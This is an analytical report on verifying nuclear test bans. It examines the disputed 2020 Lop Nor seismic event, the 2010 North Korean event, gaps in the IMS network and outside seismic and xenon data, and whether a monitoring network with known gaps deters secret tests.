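New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired the day before DiNanno's speech. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump had announced that the United States, which last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, would start testing them "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said the new tests would not include nuclear explosions, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). DiNanno told the Conference that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests.

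China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume testing. Its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, repeated this on 23 February. The American announcement makes the charge of a pretext somewhat more plausible, but an accusation made for political reasons can still be true. China's denial is also weak evidence, because China would probably deny carrying out a secret test even if it had.

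### One station and two signals

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details that seismologists could check. The signal had a magnitude of 2.75 and reached the primary seismic station PS23, at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan, at 09:18 UTC, according to the transcript in the Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). Makanchi is about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from the test site.

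The same day, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). He said both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, so these data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

Eleven days earlier, Floyd had said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test. The two statements are compatible. The first, also published by CTBTO (2026), answered reports of tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. By the second statement, journalists were asking about an exact time, and analysts could search the recordings for much fainter signals. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change between the statements hard to explain and suggests that the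 CTBTO and the United States may have been in contact.

The two events were also missing from the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov reports that the bulletin lists only one event in the area that day, a magnitude 3.87 earthquake at 10:38 UTC. EMSC (2020) gives that earthquake a magnitude of 4.2 and places it in northern Xinjiang. The earthquake happened 80 minutes after the disputed signals and in a different place.

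According to Osugi, NORSAR found the signals only at the station in Kazakhstan and could not determine exactly where they came from. An array like Makanchi can roughly estimate a source's location by itself. The order in which a wave crosses its sensors gives the direction, and the delay between the P-waves and the slower S-waves gives the distance.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) points out that the CTBTO's two positions are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. But from the Makanchi station, they lie in almost the same direction as the site, so the disagreement is mostly about distance. The CTBTO's positions are about 870 kilometres from the station, while the United States puts the source at 720. The S-waves were weak, which makes their arrival hard to time and the distance uncertain. A clear recording from another direction would have reduced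 the uncertainty.

### Explosion, earthquake or mine blast

Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. Six days later in Geneva, he called it a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes.

The weak S-waves are also the best evidence for an explosion. NORSAR's analysis found that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, which can point to an explosion. But in remarks quoted by Liang, NORSAR cautioned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. An earthquake sends out S-waves unevenly, so a station in the wrong direction may receive few of them. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) that the evidence was not strong or conclusive and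 that a natural event was still possible.

A later earthquake shows how much easier it is to tell an earthquake from an explosion when the signal is stronger. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck close to the Lop Nor test site. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) compared recordings from several stations in central Asia with older ones and found that the new recordings looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. The waves were about 100 times as large as those of the 2020 event. Even so, signals at stations in China, Europe and Australia were relatively weak, probably because the earthquake radiated unevenly.

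Yeaw ruled out mining because the signal did not look like ripple firing, in which miners set off many charges a fraction of a second apart. That is evidence against an ordinary quarry blast, but not against a single chemical charge, which would not produce the ripple pattern. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), said a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have produced the shaking.

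Kitov's study adds some indirect evidence about industrial blasting. He compared three days of IMS data with the recorded waveforms of 76 earlier events in the region, a method that can find signals too faint for the normal software. He found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which he took as a hint that most came from mines and other industry. The disputed signals also arrived within those hours, at 09:18. But Kitov did not know about them when he wrote, and he published a map of the events without most of their times, so readers cannot tell from his results whether he detected the same signals. Analysts had not reviewed his automatic detections.

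Yeaw spoke of one explosion and did not mention the second signal. An underground explosion can produce a pair of signals if the cavity then collapses, and *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, treats the second signal as such a collapse. Two small earthquakes could also produce such a pair. A collapse would have to come from the same place as the explosion, but the CTBTO's position estimates for the two signals are about 60 kilometres apart. The estimates may be too rough to rule out a collapse, but they do not support one.

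Seismic waves also cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear. Yeaw said it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that the event involved a nuclear chain reaction, but a chemical explosion of the same seismic strength could produce the same recording. Establishing a chain reaction would take radioactive traces or secret intelligence.

### How large an explosion could it have been?

If the event was an explosion in close contact with hard rock, the National Research Council's relation between magnitude and yield gives about 5 tonnes with a slope of 0.75 and about 20 tonnes with a slope of 1.0. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) attributes to Yeaw an estimate of 10 tonnes for a nuclear explosion, or 5 tonnes of conventional explosive.

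Decoupling would raise all of these figures. The table uses the Council's factors of 20 to 40 for a cavity in hard rock and 70 for one in salt. It also includes Kitov's factor of 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities.

| Estimate | No decoupling (tonnes) | Tunnel | Cavity in hard rock | Cavity in salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council relation, slope 0.75 | 5 | 25 to 50 | 100 to 200 | 350 |
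| American estimate | 10 | 50 to 100 | 200 to 400 | 700 |
| National Research Council relation, slope 1.0 | 20 | 100 to 200 | 400 to 800 | 1,400 |
| NORSAR | 3 to 15 | 15 to 150 | 60 to 600 | 210 to 1,050 |

The salt column is probably the least relevant, because Liang notes that China's past tests at Lop Nor were in granite or other rock. The magnitude is also uncertain. With a slope of 1.0, an error of 0.3 units would double or halve every estimate based on it.

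SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes would strongly suggest a nuclear explosion, because permitted chemical experiments are smaller. As evidence about the 2020 event, this argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if China used decoupling, and the seismic data do not show that it did. Without decoupling, the signal fits a chemical blast of a few tonnes.

A decoupled test would have taken a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that hiding a test of about one kiloton requires a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres. If the necessary volume grows in proportion to the yield, a test of 200 to 400 tonnes would require a radius of about 12 to 15 metres.

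### Satellite images, air samples and intelligence

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnels without leaving marks visible from above. China could also have dug a cavity before March. The images therefore count only slightly against the American claim.

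No government has announced finding radioactive material from the event. That is weak evidence against a test of 10 tonnes, or a larger one in a sealed cavity, because the rock might have trapped nearly all the radioactive gas.

The United States may have secret evidence for its accusation. Ford, a former American official who once supervised DiNanno, finds the accusation highly credible, partly because knowledge of China's preparations must have come from intelligence. That inference is reasonable, but Ford is not an independent judge, because he worked on the 2020 American report that first listed many of the concerns. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether there was more evidence than the seismic readings. In March, UNITED24 Media relayed a Washington Post report that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests, but other governments cannot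 check that claim without the underlying evidence.

### Would a complete network have settled it?

The 2020 event mainly exposed a design limit in the seismic network, meaning a weakness that would remain even if every host had built its stations and sent all their data. A political gap, by contrast, exists because a government has refused or delayed something, and it would close if that government changed its mind.

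An explosion of 500 tonnes at Lop Nor would have a magnitude of about 4.2, and its waves at Makanchi would be more than 25 times as large as those recorded there from the 2020 event. Kitov estimates that the Reviewed Event Bulletin is complete for the surrounding region only down to about magnitude 4.0. NORSAR (2002) tested a method for monitoring Lop Nor by adding recordings of past explosions, scaled down to magnitudes as low as 3.0, to real data.

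By the National Research Council's figures, even a complete network would have had a detection threshold in Asia about half a magnitude unit too high for the 2020 event.

The missing stations were also probably too far away to have recorded anything useful, because the signal was already weak at Makanchi. Pakistan's unbuilt primary station at Pari would be about 1,600 kilometres from Lop Nor, more than twice as far as Makanchi. India's station has no agreed site, but it would be about 1,800 kilometres away if built near Delhi and about 1,300 if built in Ladakh, in the far north. China's four uncertified auxiliary stations are even farther away. The nearest, at Xi'an, is about 2,000 kilometres from the test site.

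China's certified stations were probably sending data on 22 June, since the interruption of 2018 and 2019 was over, though there is no published record for that day. The United States had emphasized that interruption, but neither DiNanno in his speech nor Yeaw in his remarks at the Hudson Institute claimed that China had cut off data on the day of the alleged test. Such a claim would have strengthened their case considerably.

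Data from China's seismic stations might not have helped. The nearest one in the network, PS13 at Lanzhou, is about 1,400 kilometres from Lop Nor. NORSAR can obtain data from every IMS station, but it found the signals only at Makanchi. If Lanzhou was working normally, the waves were probably too weak to detect above the noise there.

A station much closer to the test site would have had a good chance of recording the event clearly, but the treaty does not provide for one. Kitov describes a design in which every point on the continents has at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometres. That is dense enough for explosions of around a kiloton but too sparse for one of 10 tonnes.

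Politics may have shaped this part of the design. Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that China had refused during talks to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States accepts near its own site. The Associated Press report does not include a Chinese response to this claim. Lop Nor does lack a station as close as the American primary station at Mina, Nevada, which is only about 230 kilometres from the Nevada test site. Once the negotiators had fixed the list of stations, China could build every station assigned to it and still leave Lop Nor without a close one.

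China could partly fill this gap now by releasing recordings from its own earthquake network, which is largely closed to foreigners. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told *Science* that Chinese seismologists surely had relevant data. He knows what a nearby station can offer, because he co-wrote *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions* (Schaff, Kim and Richards, 2012), which used one in north-eastern China to search for very small explosions in North Korea. The United States could also publish more of its evidence.

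### What an inspection could have settled

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could first have demanded an explanation from China. Osugi adds that China might have prevented suspicion by announcing large chemical explosions in advance. But the treaty's voluntary notification measure covers only blasts of 300 tonnes or more, and a chemical explosion that produced this signal without decoupling would have been far smaller.

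An on-site inspection was more promising. Science describes sensors used to find underground cavities from small changes in gravity and electrical resistance, and seismometers that can map new voids. Inspectors could also have sampled the soil and air for radioactive gas, which tends to escape through cracks in hard rock. Fresh fission products would have been strong evidence of a nuclear test. A cavity alone would have been weaker evidence, because about half of China's 45 declared tests were underground and the site already contains old tunnels and contamination.

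Finding nothing would have been harder to interpret, because inspectors might have searched the wrong place. The area open to an inspection is too small to include both of the CTBTO's positions and the test site. The United States would also have had to persuade the Executive Council with a signal from one station, unless it was willing to share its intelligence.

An early inspection would also have had a better chance of detecting radioactive xenon, which soon decays, but the public accusation came more than five years after the event. Inspectors could still find a cavity or long-lived radioactive material now, but they would struggle to show that either dated from June 2020.

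The lack of an inspection has a political cause, and China and the United States share responsibility for it because neither has ratified the treaty. They could still agree on visits without the treaty. According to SWP, the Biden administration invited observers from the other four permanent members of the Security Council to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

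## Scientific and national seismic networks as a substitute for missing stations

Research and national seismic stations can make up for some of the missing IMS stations, mainly by helping analysts identify an event that has already drawn attention. They helped in this way with a tiny event in North Korea on 12 May 2010, which the IMS had missed and whose cause is still in dispute. But the treaty does not require their operators to keep them running or share the data, and seismometers cannot detect radioactive gas.

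### What exists outside the IMS

The Global Seismographic Network, run by the US Geological Survey and the National Science Foundation, has about 150 stations. Anyone can download data from most of them in near real time. Some also serve as IMS auxiliary stations, so adding the two networks' totals would count those stations twice.

Many other operators belong to the International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks, which sets common data formats and encourages members to share recordings. Researchers can therefore combine data from thousands of stations. Some operators release continuous recordings immediately, but others release them later or publish only lists of earthquakes.

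National earthquake networks are often much denser than the IMS. Kim, Richards and colleagues mention in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* that Kim obtained data from more than 50 stations in China, Japan and South Korea within days of North Korea's 2009 nuclear test. Universities also install temporary networks. One of these, the NECESS Array, had 127 stations in north-eastern China between September 2009 and August 2011.

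Some governments also run their own systems for detecting nuclear explosions, such as the US Air Force's Atomic Energy Detection System, most of whose data are secret. Even an ordinary national station can record useful data that the official network lacks. South Korea's KSRS array recorded North Korea's first test in October 2006, but the IDC could not use the data in its routine processing that day, according to NORSAR (2010). The Commission certified the array the following month.

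### Open stations in China, Pakistan, India and Iran

China's uncertified stations are easier to replace than its position in the IMS suggests. The Global Seismographic Network has ten stations in China, including one at each of the four places where China has built uncertified auxiliary stations (Baijiatuan, Kunming, Sheshan and Xi'an). Another is at Urumqi, about 260 kilometres from Lop Nor. A recording from Urumqi would be an obvious check on the disputed 2020 event, but no published analysis appears to use one.

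In Pakistan, the Global Seismographic Network has a station at Nilore, near Islamabad, within a few kilometres of the site planned for the unbuilt primary station PS29. The Nilore station is a partial substitute because it has a single set of sensors, while the treaty calls for an array.

The test-ban monitoring network has no station in India or Iran. The French Geoscope network has one at Hyderabad, in southern India. India's earthquake agency runs more than 150 stations but does not make most of their recordings public. Coverage of Iran looks worst, as shown by the 2024 Semnan earthquake, which was recorded at distant stations.

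### How outside data can enter the official process

The IDC bases its bulletins on IMS data. According to *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), an event needs detections at three or more primary stations to qualify. A clear recording from an open station therefore cannot replace a missing third detection.

The treaty provides for "cooperating national facilities". Under Article IV, reprinted by CTBTO (2023), a party can ask the Secretariat to certify that a national station meets IMS standards and to arrange to authenticate its data. The party pays, and the Executive Council must agree to the designation. Even then, the IDC uses the data only when a party requests them to help clarify a suspicion or consider an inspection request.

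A neighbour of Iran or Pakistan could use this procedure to offer data from stations near the border. This would help identify a suspicious event but would not lower the network's routine detection threshold, because the IDC would not use the data continuously.

A party can also supply relevant outside data itself. The treaty's Protocol entitles it to free expert help from the IDC in analysing that data together with IMS data. The result counts as the party's own product, although every party can see it.

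Article IV also allows parties to use "national technical means", such as their own satellites and seismometers, as long as they respect international law and other states' sovereignty. Other parties must not interfere with these systems. Before the Executive Council votes on an inspection, the head of the Secretariat must pass on any additional information a party has provided about the event.

These procedures formally apply only once the treaty is in force. Until then, outside data enter the monitoring process mainly through national data centres, which can freely combine them with IMS data. The treaty expressly does not restrict the exchange of data for scientific purposes. Germany's national data centre, for example, supported Kim and colleagues' study of the 2010 event. But a government without experienced seismologists may struggle to combine data from different sources.

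### Radioactivity without an explosion

The dispute over a possible North Korean nuclear test in 2010 began when four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or its decay products between 13 and 23 May, in air that had passed over North Korea. In a 2012 paper, *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, De Geer argued that a small nuclear test on 11 May could explain the detections. One of the four stations, at Geojin near the North Korean border, was a South Korean national station outside the IMS.

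Because seismologists had not reported an explosion, any test must have been small. In *Possible North Korean Nuke Test Shows Power of CTBT Monitoring System*, Collina gives an upper limit of 50 tonnes for the yield. In *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, Wright (2013) used wind simulations to test possible origins and found that the North Korean test site was the most likely.

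De Geer first proposed five possible dates in April and May. Schaff, Kim and Richards searched those days in their 2012 study, using data from MDJ, an open station in north-eastern China. They found nothing, and concluded that no unmuffled explosion above about a tonne had taken place near the test site on those days. The seismic event that later caused the dispute happened about nine minutes after the period they searched.

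### The case for an explosion

Zhang and Wen's *Seismological evidence for a low-yield nuclear test* (2015) reported an event at 00:08:45 UTC on 12 May. The data came from stations in China's Jilin province, 80 to 200 kilometres from the test site, and were not open to other researchers.

Two explosions at nearly the same place produce similar recordings, because their waves travel through the same rock. Zhang and Wen therefore used recordings of the 2009 and 2013 nuclear tests as templates and searched for a faint match in the data from May 2010. They averaged the matches across stations for each point on a grid of possible locations. The best match was about 900 metres south and 200 metres west of the 2009 test. They estimated a magnitude of 1.44 and a yield of 2.9 tonnes, and concluded from the strength of the P-waves relative to the S-waves that the event was a nuclear explosion.

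The signal was extremely weak. At the best station, SMT, the S-type waves were about 0.08% as large as those from the 2009 test, according to Zhang and Wen.

*Electronic Supplement to Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test* checks its location method by scaling down the recordings of the 2013 test and adding noise from the day of the 2010 event. From this it estimates that its position for the 2010 event is accurate to within about 350 metres. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the check used a copy of a known explosion close to the templates. A different kind of source, or one several kilometres away, would match the templates less well.

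The seismologists Ford and Walter soon found the event in open data from the NECESS Array, so it was real. In *International Monitoring System Correlation Detection at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2015), they also measured what IMS arrays in Russia and South Korea could detect with the same kind of template. The IMS recordings contained no match, although they should have if the event had been where Zhang and Wen placed it and as large as they estimated.

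### The case for an earthquake

Kim and colleagues used recordings from another temporary network, the Dongbei network, which operated in north-eastern China from 2004 to 2011. They located the event 4 to 10 kilometres south-west of the 2009 test and estimated its magnitude at about 1.5. The greater distance could explain why the IMS data contained no match, since a template can be much less effective for events even a few kilometres away.

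To identify the event, they first measured P-to-S ratios for 12 known earthquakes and 12 known explosions recorded at MDJ. They then calculated the formula that best separated the two groups:

*D* = −4.33 + 14.43*r*₆ − 16.77*r*₇ − 12.04*r*₈ + 45.91*r*₉

Here *r*₆ is the base-10 logarithm of the P-to-S ratio at 6 hertz, and the other terms are the same measurement at 7, 8 and 9 hertz. A positive *D* indicates an explosion, and a negative *D* indicates an earthquake. If the ratio were the same at all four frequencies, the dividing line would be about 1.4.

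The formula classified all 24 events correctly, with an estimated error rate of 0.57%. It also correctly classified North Korea's first two nuclear tests in the Dongbei data, but it classified the 12 May event as an earthquake. Kim and colleagues could not get the Jilin recordings, so they read the measurements for SMT off a graph published by Zhang and Wen. A version of the formula for vertical ground motion again indicated an earthquake.

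This is the stronger of the two seismic cases because it uses more stations and an explicit rule. But the low error rate applies to MDJ, where waves from another event obscured any signal from 12 May. Kim and colleagues could not check the formula at the Dongbei stations because they had no recordings of known earthquakes from them. When they derived a similar formula from the NECESS stations and applied it to MDJ, it misclassified about half the known earthquakes as explosions. They blamed poor data and a shortage of suitable events, and called their conclusion preliminary.

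| Source | Main evidence | Magnitude | Position | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Geer | Air samples from four stations | No seismic signal known | North Korea | Small nuclear test |
| Zhang and Wen | Closed stations in Jilin | 1.44 | About 1 km from the 2009 test | Nuclear explosion of 2.9 tonnes |
| Ford and Walter | IMS arrays and open stations | No separate estimate | Not where and as large as claimed | Real event, but the claim conflicts with IMS data |
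| Kim and colleagues | Dongbei network, with MDJ for comparison | About 1.5 | 4 to 10 km from the 2009 test | Probably an earthquake |

### Where the dispute stands

Seismologists agree that something happened on 12 May, but they don't agree on exactly where it happened or what it was. In 2023 Zhang and Wen used Dongbei data to place the event near a tunnel entrance at the test site. German researchers had earlier reported weak infrasound signals from about the same time and area. A tiny explosion deep underground would be unlikely to produce such signals, though gas escaping through a tunnel might.

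The evidence from the air samples has also become stronger. Researchers found barium-140, a fission product, in data from Ussuriysk in Russia as well as Okinawa in Japan. Its presence at both stations makes a common source much more likely.

Other evidence has not settled whether North Korea conducted a nuclear test in 2010. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) found satellite images of the test site inconclusive. In 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis considered a test possible but was not persuaded that it had happened.

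The seismic event may have been an earthquake unrelated to the radioactivity. The work of Kim and colleagues therefore weakened the seismic evidence for a test, but it did not explain the air samples. An on-site inspection could have helped, and a search area centred on the test site could have included both proposed locations. But North Korea has not signed the treaty, and the seismic evidence appeared almost five years after the event.

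### Why outside stations are an unreliable replacement

The 2010 study depended partly on luck. The NECESS Array had started only eight months before the event, and both temporary networks were gone by the end of 2011, so neither could record the 2013 nuclear test. Grants and scientific interests determine where and when research networks operate, and these may have little to do with where the IMS has gaps. Permanent open stations also depend on budgets that their operators do not control.

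A government can also close an open-data station, so one in the same country as a silent IMS station may stop sending data for the same reason. Stations in neighbouring countries are safer substitutes, though usually farther away. Another difficulty is that researchers can publish a serious accusation based on recordings that others cannot obtain, as with the Jilin data.

Unlike IMS stations, most open stations do not digitally sign their data, so an accused government could claim that somebody had altered the recordings. Agreement between independently run networks makes that claim less believable, as when the NECESS data confirmed that the 2010 event was real. But many small events register clearly on only one network.

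Differences between stations also complicate comparisons. The Dongbei operators moved one station about seven kilometres in 2007 and renamed it, so Kim and colleagues had to compare the new site's recording of the 2010 event with the old site's recording of a 2006 nuclear test. Incorrect instrument calibration can distort magnitude estimates. The rock beneath a station also affects its recordings, so analysts need recordings of known earthquakes and explosions from the same station for comparison.

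Even a nearby open station may be less sensitive than a more distant array. MDJ and a South Korean station outside the IMS recorded an aftershock of a North Korean nuclear test on 11 September 2016. But according to *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, single stations like these miss the weakest aftershocks. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) reports that, for almost all such aftershocks below magnitude 3, only two IMS stations, both arrays, detect the signals.

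Outside data are therefore better for investigating a known event than for detecting one in the first place. Analysts can search much more sensitively when they have a template and a short period to examine. Kim and colleagues also searched two years of NECESS data for events like the one on 12 May and got 6,373 detections. Most of those they inspected looked like quarry blasts, and none was a similar event near the test site.

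### Why seismic data cannot replace air samples

Because seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, replacing a missing radionuclide station takes another air sampler, however many seismometers are nearby.

Governments can sometimes provide a substitute for a missing station. After North Korea's 2006 test, a team took a mobile xenon sampler to South Korea. Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues (2009) report in *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* that the team collected five samples near the border between 11 and 14 October, two to five days after the test, and sent them to Stockholm for analysis. PNNL (2009), an American government laboratory, described the detection of radioactive xenon as the only independent confirmation that the explosion was nuclear.

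A mobile sampler works only if enough gas escapes and a country downwind lets the team in quickly. Analysts also have to distinguish a test's xenon from normal emissions. *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening* (Liu, Kunkle and colleagues, 2024) describes how CTBTO analysts do this using the proportions of different xenon isotopes. A sample taken late may no longer contain enough of the short-lived isotopes for this comparison.

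There is no open worldwide network of xenon detectors comparable to the Global Seismographic Network. A large country can also be hard to monitor from outside. After the 2019 accident at Nyonoksa, a simulated plume took ten days to reach an IMS station outside Russia, so a mobile sampler across the border would have had little to collect in the first week.

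## Whether a network with known gaps deters a secret test

Even with help from research stations and foreign air samplers, the monitoring network can miss a small explosion. It may still deter one, because if the penalty for being caught were heavy enough, a government might give up a test it would probably get away with. The missing stations probably make little difference to whether a government is deterred from a test of a kiloton or more. The network probably does very little to deter tests of a few tonnes or less, and completing it would not change that.

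### How high the chance of detection must be

Suppose a government gains *G* from a test that goes undetected and loses *L* if it is caught. If *p* is the chance of detection, testing is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. Not testing is worth zero, so the government does better to comply when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control agreements in general. If a state would lose four times as much from being caught as it would gain from an undetected violation, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it.

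The table applies the condition to the earlier example of a five-station network that needs three detections. Losing one station lowers the chance of detection from 68% to 48%.

| Loss if caught (gain = 1) | Chance of detection needed | Decision with five stations | Decision with four stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | Test | Test |
| 1 | 50% | Comply | Test |
| 4 | 20% | Comply | Comply |

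The missing station changes the decision only when the loss from being caught is about as large as the gain from an undetected test. In the denser network of ten stations, removing one lowers the chance of detection from 98.8% to 97.5%. That would change the decision only for a government whose loss would be very small, between about 1% and 3% of its gain.

A real tester can also choose the size of its explosion, so a gap may lead to a larger test rather than determine whether a test happens at all. If the tester accepts a 20% risk, losing one of five stations allows an explosion about 20 to 30% larger. A loss as large as the one NORSAR found in southwest Asia in 2001 would allow one three to four times as large.

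### Errors, weak penalties and informed testers

The simple condition assumes that nobody falsely accuses a compliant government. Avenhaus adds false accusations to the model. If a compliant government has a 10% chance of being falsely accused, and a false accusation has a payoff of −2, its expected payoff from complying is −0.2 instead of zero. The chance of detection needed to deter a test in the example then rises from 20% to 24%. Lowering the standard of evidence for an accusation would catch more tests but also make compliance less attractive.

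To deter a test, detection must also lead to blame. If other governments would accept the evidence and punish the tester only half the time, the chance of detection needed to deter a test rises from 20% to 40%. If they would do so less than one time in five, even certain detection would not deter it. The disputed 2020 event near Lop Nor suggests that blame is unlikely for very small explosions, because the network recorded signals whose cause nobody could establish.

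The penalty for being caught may be small. RFE/RL reported in February 2026 that Christopher Yeaw, the American official who gave details of the Lop Nor accusation, said the United States would no longer keep to a strict zero-yield standard if its competitors went on testing. The penalty would then be that the United States tests too. China has declared 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China might learn more from a return to testing, in which case the threat would be a weak deterrent.

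Finally, the average chance of detection matters little to a tester who knows where the gaps are. A host country knows whether its own stations are sending data, and it can choose the site, day and weather for a test. Avenhaus found a similar problem on Munich's public transport, where ticket inspections were about as frequent as theory recommended, but regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked.

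### The case that gaps matter little

Different sensors can together deter a test that none would deter alone. If seismic stations have a 15% chance of catching a test and all other methods together have a 10% chance, the combined chance is 23.5%, which is above the 20% in the example. This assumes that the methods fail independently, but a deep, well-sealed explosion might defeat several at once.

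The tester also has to guess what foreign intelligence services can see. National networks are more sensitive than the IMS in some regions, according to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025), which Daryl Kimball wrote for the Arms Control Association, the pro-treaty American group he directs. A government can look up the treaty's list of stations, but not which of its officials talk to foreigners or what a satellite has photographed.

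Kimball also argues that the tests most likely to escape detection are of little military use. He cites the 2012 National Academies study, which found that experienced nuclear powers would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton to deploy strategic weapons beyond the range of designs they had already tested. Such tests would probably be detectable even if a country tried to hide them. Needing several tests also raises the risk of being caught. If each test has a 10% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of three is 27%. That figure assumes the chances are independent, but a permanent gap in the network could hide all three tests.

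Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, made a broader claim in April 2026, saying that any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it and that everyone would know if it did (UNifeed, *UN / Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2026). The first part is too strong. As Kimball notes, the United States was confident enough in the simple design of the Hiroshima bomb to use it without a test. A new nuclear state would have much more trouble developing a compact thermonuclear warhead for a long-range missile without testing.

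According to the Carnegie Endowment, some weapons experts considered significant Russian cheating unlikely because Russian warheads tend to have robust designs. Very small tests would therefore bring Russia little benefit, while getting caught would cause it serious political damage.

### The case that gaps matter

The opposing view contributed to the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. According to Kimball, the debate centred on the unfinished monitoring network and on whether the United States could maintain its warheads without testing. C. Paul Robinson, then director of Sandia National Laboratories, told a Senate committee that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. Schneider (2025) quotes this testimony in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear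 Testing* to support resuming American tests.

Schneider's main technical point is that a small test can be useful. Modern warheads usually contain a small amount of hydrogen gas that undergoes fusion and boosts the first stage of the explosion. A 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reportedly found that tests of up to 500 tons would let designers study how this gas ignites and begins to burn. The network's stated detection limit is also about 500 tonnes, so a country could learn something useful from a test just below it.

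Even smaller tests might help develop some weapons. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study, also quoted by Schneider, concluded that Russia could develop a nuclear weapon with a 10-ton yield from experiments with yields measured in kilograms. This weakens the claim that small tests are useless but doesn't contradict the 2012 study, which was about new strategic weapons rather than tiny battlefield ones.

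The National Academies found that a tester who accepted a 10% risk of detection could hide a fully decoupled test of up to one kiloton in most of the relevant regions. A tester willing to accept a 20% risk could go somewhat higher, but 10 kilotons looks implausible. Schneider therefore goes too far when he writes that a tester could hide explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons by using cavities, salt mines and regions with many earthquakes.

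A host country can also create a gap when it needs one by switching off its stations, as Russia probably did after the missile accident of August 2019. A government could try to hide a nuclear test the same way, but the shutdown would attract attention, as it did in 2019, and seismic stations abroad would keep recording. Switching stations off would therefore work best for an explosion too small for foreign seismometers to identify but large enough to release detectable gas.

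Israel treats the gaps as a reason not to ratify the treaty. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reports that, at a conference in September 2025, Israel complained that other Middle Eastern countries had not finished their stations or were not making data available. Israel called robust verification in the region one of its main considerations before ratifying. It also said ratification would depend on the overall regional situation, so completing the stations might not be enough.

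### The allegations against Russia

American officials have repeatedly accused Russia of secretly conducting very small nuclear tests. If they are right, the network and everything that supplements it have failed to deter at least one government. Schneider quotes most of the statements in the table. The April 2025 entry comes from TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges (Updated)* and the February 2026 entry from KRDO, an American broadcaster.

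| Date | American statement about Russia |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency says Russia is "probably" not keeping to zero yield. |
| 2020 | The State Department says Russian experiments have created nuclear yield. It does not know how many self-sustaining chain reactions, if any, Russia set off in 2019. |
| 2022 | The State Department says some activities since 1996 have failed to meet the zero-yield standard. |
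| 2024 | The State Department remains "concerned" about Russian and Chinese adherence. |
| April 2025 | The State Department repeats that Russia has carried out supercritical tests, meaning ones with a self-sustaining chain reaction. |
| November 2025 | Senator Tom Cotton says the CIA has confirmed to him that it believes both Russia and China have carried out supercritical tests. |
| February 2026 | Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, repeats the accusation against Russia. |

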